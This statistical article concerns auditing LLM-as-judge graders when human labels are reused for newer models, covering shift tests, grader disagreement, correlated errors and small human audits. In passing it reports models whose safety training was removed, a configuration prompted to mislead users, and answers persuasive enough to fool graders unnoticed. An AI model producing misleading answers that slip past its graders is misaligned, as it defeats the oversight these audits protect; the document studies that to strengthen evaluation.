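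The Wasserstein distance is probably the most useful of the three for most evaluators, because it is in score points and reflects how far scores moved. It has no standard table of significance thresholds, since its distribution under chance depends on the data, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes. The evaluator can get a p-value by shuffling the old and new tags within each prompt, as with embeddings. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has standard thresholds, but with large samples it flags trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a group's share rose from 50 to 50.5 percent in a sample of 100,000, and the p-value was 0.0015.

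Comparing whole score distributions can reveal changes that leave the average steady. For example, a new model might give better answers to most questions but refuse more of the others, and the two changes could cancel out.

### Scores the old labels don't cover

Each part of a calibration map is only as reliable as the labels used to fit it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting the share of the new model's scores that fall outside the range of human-labeled scores. They also check how steep the map is in the lowest and highest tenths of the labeled scores. If many new scores are out of range and the map is flat at its edges, their software does not report an absolute score.

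Suppose the labeled answers scored between 2 and 8 out of 10, and the map predicts that 85 percent of answers scoring 8 are right. A stronger model scores above 8 on 30 percent of its answers. If the map extends its last value, it predicts that 85 percent of those answers are right. Even if higher scores never mean worse answers, the true share could be anywhere from 85 to 100 percent. This leaves 4.5 points of uncertainty in the model's overall accuracy, nearly the whole 5-point tolerance from the running example.

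The range check is easy to pass. A single labeled answer with a score of 10 extends the range to the top of the scale, and a pass/fail grader can never go out of range. Counting the labels at each score, or in each band of scores, is more informative.

Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale, where the grader no longer separates good answers from better ones. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), a grader scored summaries by five models on three public datasets. On a 10-point scale for avoiding made-up content, every model averaged at least 9.97 on every dataset. On a private set of contracts, the averages of eight models on the same criterion differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries still differed in the share of key details about people, companies and other entities that they preserved, which ranged from 14 to 46 percent.

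Scores can bunch together because of the grader or because of the answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several graders scored the same attempts at research-level mathematics. Two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Having the grader re-mark the anchors, which are old answers, helps separate the two causes. If its scores on them are still spread out, the new model's scores are bunched because its answers are better or because they share a feature that raises the grader's scores.

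A ceiling effect also makes every measure in the table less sensitive. If 93 percent of each model's answers get the top score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can't exceed 0.07, however much the answers differ in quality. Evaluators are likely to have this problem when they compare the best models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that among ten frontier models, differences between the models explained only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

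### A test that can stop at any time

Evaluators often want to look at the scores as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this causes the same false alarms as Li's rolling window. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid them with *testing by betting*, in which a bettor stakes imaginary money on a difference between the two models. The test works as follows:

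1. The null hypothesis is that the two models' score distributions are at most ε apart, where ε is the change the auditor will tolerate. The distance is the largest difference in averages that a small neural network, from a restricted class, can produce between the two sets of scores.
2. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
3. Both models answer the next prompt, and a fixed scoring function gives each answer a score from 0 to 1.
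4. A network φ, trained only on earlier rounds, converts each score into a number. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε).
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor stops and concludes that the change exceeds ε. For a 5 percent test, this threshold is 20. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, and the next round begins.

If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can check after every prompt without raising the false-alarm rate.

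In the running example, the improved model has a pass rate of 0.675. Suppose ε is zero and the network has learned that the new model passes more often. The network multiplies the wealth by 1.3 when only the new model passes, by 0.7 when only the old one does, and by 1 otherwise. If the two verdicts on each prompt are independent, the wealth rises on 32 percent of prompts and falls on 17 percent. It then grows by about 2.3 percent per prompt on average and reaches 20 after roughly 130 prompts.

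#### Results on toxicity and translation

In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues started with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained away their safety behavior, saving ten versions of each along the way. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the outputs. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected a change even in the versions closest to the original Llama model almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when they compared each original model with itself.

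The researchers then trained Llama on unrelated tasks, such as describing code in words, and set ε to the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. The test flagged all five resulting models every time. The model furthest from the original was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less.

The translation experiment used BLEU, which scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a reference. The tolerance ε was the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B (average BLEU 0.168) from the multilingual model Aya 23 8B (0.297) in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. It found no difference between larger versions of the two models in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though Llama averaged 0.079 and Aya 0.123. Worked examples had raised the larger Llama's score almost as much, to 0.121, so the tolerance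 was large enough to cover the gap between the models.

#### What the test means for old labels

This ε is a distance between score distributions, not the tolerance for error from reused labels. An alarm can also reflect an improvement, as when the test flagged Aya for translating better. Neither experiment measured whether the scoring tool made different mistakes on the new model's outputs. Richter and colleagues warn that with an imperfect scorer, an alarm may reflect a change unrelated to the behavior of interest.

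The lack of an alarm is not evidence of transfer either, because the test's null hypothesis is that the change is small, whereas an equivalence test's would be that the change is too large. Dividing by exp(ε) also makes the test conservative. In the running example, with an ε of just 0.03, the distance between the two sets of verdicts can be almost 0.15 by Richter and colleagues' definition and the bettor's wealth would still shrink over time, so the test would probably never raise an alarm.

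### A false alarm and a miss

Given enough answers, every method so far would flag the improved model in the running example, even though its pass rate rose from 0.525 to 0.675 only because it answers correctly more often. As explained earlier, this alarm is false if the evaluator is reusing the error rates but correct if they are reusing the calibration map.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose another new model is right only 40 percent of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.725. Sensitivity is still 0.90. The pass rate is

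0.90 × 0.40 + 0.275 × 0.60 = 0.525

which is exactly the old value. The correction and the map both estimate an accuracy of 50 percent, which is 10 points too high and twice the tolerance.

Using the full scores instead of pass/fail verdicts may not help. If a third of the wrong answers now score 1, 22 percent score 2, 17.5 percent score 3, 15 percent score 4 and 12.5 percent score 5, the overall distribution matches the old models' in the table, apart from rounding. All three distances are then essentially zero, and collecting more answers would not reveal the problem. This is an example of the earlier proof that identical unlabeled data can be consistent with different accuracies.

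Only an exact coincidence of this kind would hide the failure completely, but a partial one is enough to keep a signal below its threshold. A coincidence like this is most likely when a developer has trained a model on feedback that resembles the grader's preferences. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a grader can overstate the improvement from an update when it has the same biases as the signal used to develop that update.

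### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

Several comparisons make a score shift easier to interpret, though none of them can replace human labels.

#### Matched prompts

As with embeddings, both models should answer the same prompts. The evaluator can then also count the questions whose verdict changed. Suppose that between two runs of the old model, 60 of 1,000 questions go from pass to fail and 60 go from fail to pass. If 140 change in each direction between the old model and the new one, the pass rate still stays the same, but the models are clearly passing on different questions. People can start by reading the answers whose verdicts changed.

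#### Difficulty bands

The evaluator can group the questions by how often the old models got them right according to the human labels, and compare the grader's scores within each group. The grouping must not depend on the new model's results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly lets a grader's error rates differ between parts of an evaluation set, because graders are often better at some parts than others.

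Comparing pass rates within difficulty bands can reveal changes that cancel out in the overall pass rate. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the old models answered 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones correctly. Their pass rates were 75 and 30 percent. The model whose accuracy fell to 40 percent might answer 70 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones correctly. With the lower specificity, its pass rates are about 71 and 34 percent. It is suspicious for a model to seem worse at easy questions but better at hard ones. A more lenient grader would explain the higher pass rate on hard questions, because most answers to them are wrong and the grader now passes more wrong answers.

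These differences are so small that detecting either one 80 percent of the time would take roughly 2,400 answers per band from each model. Comparing bands can also fail to reveal the problem at all. If the new model instead got 75 percent of the easy questions and 5 percent of the hard ones right, its pass rates would be 74 and 31 percent, almost the same as before.

#### Answers with similar features

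Comparing the scores of answers with similar length or style shows whether a shift in the distribution comes from a change in the mix of answers, as it did when the persuasive model wrote more full explanations. If so, the evaluator can reweight the old labels to match the new mix, but can't confirm from the scores that similar answers are right as often as before.

#### Questions with an answer key

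Any questions whose answers code can check give a separate estimate of how much the model has improved. If the grader's error rates are unchanged, the pass rate should rise by J times the gain in accuracy. Suppose the new model scores 20 points higher on the questions code can check. If it improved as much on the open-ended ones, their pass rate should rise by 0.75 × 20, or 15 points, to 67.5 percent. If the pass rate is instead 74.9 percent, either the grader is more lenient on the new model's answers or the model improved more on the open-ended questions, and the extra 7.4 points could come from either. People would have to label some of the open-ended answers to find out which.

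## Disagreement among several graders

By comparing two graders' verdicts, an evaluator can detect some grading errors without labeling any answers. If the graders give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them must be wrong.

### What disagreement between two graders implies

Call the graders A and B. With pass/fail verdicts, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. Adding their error rates counts the answers on which both are wrong twice, and on those answers they agree. So

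disagreement = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × rate at which both err

and therefore

average error rate = disagreement / 2 + rate at which both err

Two graders' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Their disagreement rate doesn't give a useful upper limit, because both graders could be wrong on every answer where they agree. If they disagree on 14 percent of answers, their average error rate could be anything from 7 to 93 percent. The table shows two of the possibilities.

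| | Errors of 10% and 12% | Errors of 20% and 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 82% | 72% |
| Only A wrong | 6% | 6% |
| Only B wrong | 8% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 14% |
| Disagreement | 14% | 14% |

A rise in disagreement is evidence that the graders are making more errors. Suppose the first column describes the old models' answers, so the average error rate is 11 percent. If the graders disagree on more than 22 percent of the new model's answers, their average error rate must have gone up. A smaller rise is weaker evidence, because it can happen without any change in the error rates. Disagreement would go from 14 to 18 percent if the graders shared mistakes on 2 percent of answers instead of 4.

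The graders' average error rate nearly doubles from the first column to the second, but their disagreement rate stays the same, so a steady disagreement rate is not evidence of safety.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to build alarms that never go off falsely. For example, if an evaluator needs both graders to be at least 95 percent accurate, disagreement on more than 10 percent of answers proves that at least one falls short, but not which one. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), points out that logical consistency can never detect that graders who agree are wrong.

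### Solving for error rates with three graders

With three graders and two strong assumptions, the disagreements determine every grader's error rate. The errors must be independent, so that a mistake by one grader makes a mistake by another no more likely. They must also be symmetric, meaning that each grader fails right answers as often as it passes wrong ones. The rate at which A and B both err is then the product of their error rates, a and b, and the identity becomes

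1 − 2 × disagreement = (1 − 2a) × (1 − 2b)

For a grader with symmetric errors, 1 − 2a is just Youden's J.

Suppose A and B disagree on 18 percent of answers, A and C on 26 percent, and B and C on 26 percent. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's J, which is 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64. So A's J is 0.8 and its error rate is 10 percent. B's J is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, so its error rate is also 10 percent. C's J is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so its error rate is 20 percent. The equations also hold if all three values of J are negative, so the evaluator has to assume that the graders do better than chance.

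*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) developed this approach for classifiers, along with a version that relaxes the independence assumption. On two real datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

The trouble starts when graders share errors. The table applies the three-grader formula to two cases where they do.

| | True errors (A, B, C) | Disagreements (AB, AC, BC) | Estimated errors (A, B, C) |
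|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10%, 10%, 20% | 18%, 26%, 26% | 10%, 10%, 20% |
| One answer in ten fools all three | 19%, 19%, 28% | 16.2%, 23.4%, 23.4% | 8.9%, 8.9%, 17.6% |
| A and B err together on 14% of answers | 20%, 20%, 20% | 12%, 32%, 32% | 6.4%, 6.4%, 29.4% |

In the second row, the true error rates rise by 8 or 9 points, but the estimates fall. In the third row, the formula treats the agreement between A and B as a sign of accuracy, so it makes them look three times as good as they are and attributes the disagreement to C, the only grader whose errors are independent.

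Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which lets sensitivity and specificity differ. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe it as estimating the hidden true labels and the graders' error rates together. For pass/fail verdicts, it works like this:

1. Guess whether each answer is right, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each grader's sensitivity and specificity and the share of right answers.
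3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, which gives more weight to graders that look accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes that graders' errors are independent of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. When they aren't, step 3 counts one shared mistake as several pieces of evidence, and step 2 then gives more credit to the graders that made it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that the assumption suits language models poorly because they share training data, architectures and prompt templates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried the method on the verdicts of nine language models. It was right on 70.7 percent of items in one dataset and 89.5 percent in another, compared with 72.0 and 88.7 percent for a plain majority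 vote.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The study covered 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on HELM, against a third by chance, and 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face, against 12.7 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

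This measures something slightly different from the shared error in the identity, since it starts from questions that both models missed. Kim and colleagues also used models as graders, marking other models' answers against the grader's own. Each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. An old validation set made up of weaker models' answers would not reveal the second kind of error.

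*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity with a statistic that is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Without an answer key, nine grader models marked free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers checked these marks against the models' multiple-choice results on the same questions. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen grader passed 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

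Studies of grading panels find much the same. Kohli's nine graders came from seven model families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of *effective votes*:

effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

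For nine graders this gives 2.18, and adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Graders may share some errors because the questions are hard, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions after finding 38 items in one dataset that all 32 of its graders got wrong. Kohli tested this by shuffling each grader's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. The average correlation between graders' errors fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of it. The cause hardly matters to an evaluator, because disagreement among graders cannot reveal an error they all make, whether it comes from a hard question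 or from common training data.

More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for graders. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected by chance.

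On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three graders were right 71 percent of the time, and when one was wrong, another was also wrong 72 percent of the time. By the identity, two of them would disagree on roughly 6 percent of the RewardBench pairs and 16 percent of the safety pairs. Disagreement was therefore higher where the graders were less accurate, but a disagreement rate of 16 percent only guarantees an average error rate of at least 8 percent, and the actual rate was 29 percent.

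How far agreement among models can be trusted depends heavily on the type of task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never all wrong on the same problem in a set of 530 math problems, but they were all wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, mostly because they followed the same convention or rule of thumb. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 LLM graders agreed with one another on subjective criteria about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66 percent of the level people reached among themselves. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

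### Predicting accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, across many neural networks and datasets, the agreement between pairs of networks on old data predicted their agreement on new data along a straight line. Accuracy on old data predicted accuracy on new data along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line without labeling the new data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy there. This method beat the alternatives of its time. The paper didn't claim that the pattern was universal, and it suggested checking that the agreement points lie on a line before using the method.

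Later findings on language models make this method hard to rely on for graders. It works only if agreement and accuracy move together, and shared errors let agreement stay high while accuracy falls. Between the two datasets of Hossain and colleagues, agreement fell by about 10 points and accuracy by 21. This suggests how far agreement can understate a loss of accuracy, though it doesn't test the method, which fits a line through many models. The check on the line can't show whether accuracy moves with agreement, because it uses only agreement. An evaluator could still backtest the method on past models.

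### Choosing a panel

A panel of graders is more useful when its members make mistakes on different answers. The table shows how correlated errors were between graders that differed in various ways.

| What differs | Error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of one grader's verdicts | 0.66 to 0.71 (MiniMax), 0.94 to 0.97 (Qwen3) | Yang and colleagues |
| Training seed of one model | 0.36 to 0.39 | Hossain and colleagues |
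| Model family | 0.39, against 0.44 within a family | Kohli |
| Developer, among frontier models | 0.42, against 0.40 among Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues |
| Capability (frontier model and small open-weight model) | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

Asking one grader several times adds little. The smallest Qwen3 model that Yang and colleagues tested was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. Using graders from different developers works better, but it doesn't make their votes much more independent. Varying the prompt helped even less in Kohli's experiments, where new wording or a reversed order of labels left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the graders to reason step by step reduced that to 1.94.

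Mixing strong and weak graders lowers the correlation, but the extra disagreement comes mostly from the weak grader's mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' study, frontier models were right 89 percent of the time on average and small models 66 percent. A typical mixed pair would disagree on about 35 percent of answers, and the weak grader would be wrong in roughly five out of six of those cases.

Giving graders different information is probably more promising. A grader that can look up references would fail answers with invented references that text-only graders pass, and their disagreement would expose the problem. One grader could also have a reference answer while another runs the code. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), graders worked from the same fixed evidence, and a Qwen and a Gemma model gave the same wrong verdict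 on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Using graders with different designs may not be enough by itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models repeated 84 confident errors by another type of grader in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would be expected.

A reasonable panel therefore has three to five competent graders from different developers, at least one with a reference answer or tools. Kohli's first five graders provided 90 percent of the effective votes of all nine. At least one grader should also be unrelated to the new model, given what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found about similar models.

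### Setting a baseline

To interpret disagreement among graders, the evaluator first needs to know how much is normal for the panel. The evaluator runs every grader on the validation set and records each one's sensitivity and specificity, how often each pair disagrees on correct and on incorrect answers, and how often both graders in a pair are wrong.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds a second grader with the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.85), and that the two graders' errors on the old answers are independent given the true label. The graders then disagree on 18 percent of right answers and 25.5 percent of wrong ones. If their error rates and independence carry over to the new model, their overall disagreement rate must be between those two figures, whatever the model's accuracy, and their pass rates must match. The table shows the results for the persuasive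 model, which is right 70 percent of the time.

| | Disagreement | Only the first grader passes | Only the second grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old models | 21.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| New model fools only the first grader | 23.3% | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| New model fools both on the same answers | 18.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

If only the first grader has become more lenient, total disagreement barely changes, rising by less than one standard error with 1,000 answers from each side. The direction of disagreement shows the change much more clearly, because the first grader's pass rate is now 7.4 percentage points higher than the second's, a gap of almost five standard errors. Evaluators should therefore count the answers that only the first grader passes separately from those that only the second passes.

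If the persuasive answers fool both graders, disagreement falls to 18.0 percent. The verdicts look much like those for a model that is right 80 percent of the time, for which the baseline predicts 19.5 percent disagreement. With a sample of 1,000 answers, the evaluator couldn't reliably distinguish the two rates, so they would accept the same 10-point overestimate as before, and the second grader would appear to confirm it.

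The baseline should also compare how often the graders agree with one another to how often they agree with people. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found that a panel of 16 votes was worth only about two or three, and it recommends making this comparison before interpreting a consensus. If the graders agree with each other much more than with the human labels, they share errors. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two graders that each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders and found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points on one benchmark. Graders' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a baseline from one task shouldn't be used for another.

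Hossain and colleagues suggest labeling about 100 items to set up a panel, and again when the graders or the task change. That is enough to roughly estimate each grader's accuracy, but too few to estimate how often graders err together. If two graders err together on 4 percent of answers, 100 labels would contain about four such cases, and the 95 percent interval for that rate would run from 1 to 10 percent. They also advise counting answers rather than votes when testing for a difference. In one set of comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a significant result 79 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a test that counted each item once.

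### Choosing which answers people label

Errors are more common when graders disagree. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority was wrong on 36.9 percent of the items where any grader dissented, about four times the rate on unanimous items. But at least one grader dissented on 68 percent of all items. Labeling all of those would have caught about 90 percent of the panel's errors, while saving only about a third of the work of labeling every item.

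On five benchmarks, Ba and colleagues tested how well a divided vote predicts a wrong majority. The probability that a wrongly decided item had a more divided vote than a correctly decided one was between 0.52 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Their own score, which also uses the graders' confidence and, where available, whether verdicts change when the answers are swapped or the rubric is tightened, reached 0.63 to 0.79 on the same measure. It flagged one item on which every grader chose the wrong answer, because the verdicts were unusually sensitive to such changes. Another sign of a fragile verdict is that it depends on a group of graders who make similar errors. In the RewardBench data of Hossain and colleagues, removing one such group turned a wrong majority into a right one for 104 of 319 items.

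Labeling only the disputed answers is a mistake, no matter how the evaluator ranks the answers. In the two-grader example at the start, only A is wrong on 6 percent of answers and only B on 8 percent, in both columns. People who labeled every disputed answer would get identical results whether the graders' average error rate was 11 or 21 percent. The two cases differ only in how often the graders are wrong when they agree, which is about 5 percent of the time in the first case and 16 percent in the second. Labeling a random 100 of the answers they agree on would usually be enough to tell the cases apart. The evaluator can still label disputed answers at a higher rate, as long as the final estimate weights each label to correct for the unequal sampling.

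## A small human-labeled audit of the new model's outputs

To find out whether the grader agrees with people about the new model's answers, someone has to label some of those answers. A sentinel audit does this with a small random sample, in six steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the tolerance, the number of labels, and what to reuse (the calibration map or the grader's error rates).
2. Draw answers at random from the new model's outputs, with at most one per prompt.
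3. Have people label them under the original instructions, without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the grader scored it.
4. Subtract the map's prediction from each human label to get the residual.
5. Calculate the mean residual and its 90 percent interval, which is the mean ± 1.645 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of labels.
6. Reuse the map if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and reject it if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

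The random draw matters because the residuals of hand-picked answers are weak evidence about the rest. According to the documentation for *CJE*, the software that accompanies Landesberg and Narayan's paper, hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse the result of a comparison without warning. Blinding matters because a labeler who sees that the grader passed an answer may judge it more leniently, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. The evaluator also can't audit the map with labels used to fit it.

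Suppose the evaluator in the running example labels 200 of the persuasive model's answers, and the sample happens to match the true rates. The residuals are in percentage points.

| Grader | People | Answers | Residual from the map | Residual from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Right | 129 | +14.3 | −13.3 |
| Pass | Wrong | 21 | −85.7 | −113.3 |
| Fail | Right | 11 | +89.5 | +120.0 |
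| Fail | Wrong | 39 | −10.5 | +20.0 |
| Mean | | | +3.1 | −10.0 |
| 90 percent interval | | | −1.2 to +7.4 | −15.5 to −4.5 |

The last column applies the same audit to the Rogan-Gladen correction. With the old error rates, the correction is equivalent to counting each pass as (1 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75, or 1.133, and each fail as (0 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75, or −0.20. The corrected estimate is the average of these values over all the outputs, although neither value is a possible accuracy for a single answer.

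With a tolerance of 5 points, the audit is inconclusive for both the map and the correction. But nearly all of the correction's interval lies below −5 points, so the evaluator has good reason not to reuse the error rates.

The grader's specificity has fallen by 20 points, but the map's mean residual is only about 3 points because the grader's leniency offsets most of the map's underestimate of the better model. An evaluator could still use the grader and map to estimate the model's average accuracy, but could not rely on the grader to catch wrong answers.

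### The mean-residual test in practice

Landesberg and Narayan audit a map with a t-test of whether its mean residual is zero. They recommend labeling about 50 to 200 answers from each new model for this test. If the mean residual doesn't differ significantly from zero, the model passes and the evaluator can reuse the map.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena), and five configurations answered every prompt. The base configuration was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, and the labels for the map came from its answers. GPT-4.1 nano graded the answers. GPT-5 provided the reference labels by scoring the same answers under the same instructions, at about 16 times the cost. The audit then tested the map on the other four configurations, using labels for a quarter of the outputs.

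| Configuration | Difference from the base | Overlap | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | New random seed | 79.6% | Pass |
| Alternative prompt | Told to imagine several responses and give the most helpful | 49.4% | Pass |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | Pass |
| Unhelpful | Told to confuse and mislead the user | 25.6% | Fail |

The unhelpful configuration's mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the map overrated its answers by 31 points.

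The overlap column shows the share of the base's answers that would be typical of the other configuration, judging by the probabilities that configuration assigns to their words. Overlap didn't separate the map's one failure from its successes, since the premium model passed with less overlap with the base than the unhelpful model, which failed. These are only four cases, and the overlap estimates are rough, since an exact copy should score 90 percent and the clone scored 79.6.

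The experiment was a fairly easy test of the audit. With residuals as spread out as those in the running example, about a dozen labels would usually reveal a 31-point bias. The clone is the same model, so it was expected to pass. The premium model and the alternative prompt are more informative, but both were about as good as the base, at roughly 0.75. The experiment did not include a model much better than the one behind the map.

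The reference labels are a bigger limitation. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same developer and may share errors, which would not appear in the residuals. The *CJE* documentation describes the study as "not human validation". It also reports a test on 29,511 HealthBench records graded by physicians, where two graders were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 points. Estimates calibrated with 5 percent of the physicians' labels came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from the full set of labels. But those labels came from the same records as the test, so this is evidence for calibrating with fresh labels rather than for reusing old ones.

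#### A model that grades its own work

In a second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used 257 short programming problems, with unit tests as the reference. The grader, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each program would pass. They fitted the map on programs written by GPT-4o and audited it on programs written by GPT-4o mini. The mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), which they attribute to the grader favoring its own work.

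A simpler explanation is that the grader can hardly tell working programs from broken ones, so it gives the same result whichever model wrote them. Landesberg and Narayan report a J of only 0.05 on code. GPT-4o passed 87.4 percent of the tests and GPT-4o mini 80.9 percent, a difference of 6.5 points. The mean residual was −6.5 points, which means that the map predicted 87.4 percent for both models, so on average the grader's scores didn't reflect the difference between them. Whatever the cause, the audit correctly showed that the map overrated GPT-4o mini.

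#### When the share of good answers changes

Landesberg and Narayan found that the map's bias grows with the change in the share of good outputs. They used 9,999 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the first answer won about half the time, and varied the share of first-answer wins in the labeled set. When that share was 30 percent, the map's estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70 percent, the estimate was 14 points too high. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points throughout. But when the shares matched, the map was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the correction.

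An audit of the map can therefore fail just because the new model is better. In the running example's first scenario, where only the model's accuracy changed, the mean residual was almost 9 points. A t-test with 100 labels would reject the map about 80 percent of the time, even though the error rates were safe to reuse. The evaluator should test whichever quantity the final estimate will use.

### How many labels a pass requires

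A pass means little if the test has low power. For the t-test, the chance of detecting a bias is approximately

power = Φ(bias × √n / s − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The evaluator can estimate s before collecting any labels. If the map is right, an answer with predicted value p has a residual variance of p(1 − p). In the running example, 74.9 percent of the answers have p = 0.857 and the rest have p = 0.105, so the average variance is 0.115 and s is about 0.34. With 100 labels, the power to detect a 5-point bias is then Φ(0.05 × 10 / 0.34 − 1.96), or 31 percent. A map with a bias equal to the whole tolerance would therefore pass more than two thirds of the time.

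Auditing several models makes passing even easier if the evaluator uses the standard correction for multiple tests. Landesberg and Narayan lowered their significance threshold to 1.25 percent because they tested four configurations. At that threshold, an audit with 100 labels would detect a 5-point bias only 15 percent of the time. The correction reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are the more serious mistake here.

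The older documentation by Landesberg and Narayan shows the problem in an example audit of 48 labels. The mean error was +0.7 points, with an interval from −5 to +6. The verdict was "PASS", but an evaluator with a 5-point tolerance could not have ruled out an unacceptable bias. The current *CJE* documentation adds a verdict of "inconclusive" and marks a reused map as "not checked" until it is graded in a separate audit.

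#### Equivalence tests

The usual equivalence test, which *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) credits to Schuirmann (1987), consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the tolerance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes it for checking a language model's estimates against human ones. For an audit, the evaluator approves the map only if both of these hold:

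(mean residual + tolerance) / (s/√n) > 1.645

(mean residual − tolerance) / (s/√n) < −1.645

Both hold exactly when the 90 percent interval lies within the tolerance, which is the rule in step 6. If the true bias equals or exceeds the tolerance, the chance of approving the map is at most 5 percent.

The number of labels that gives an 80 percent chance of approving a map with no bias is

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × s / tolerance)²

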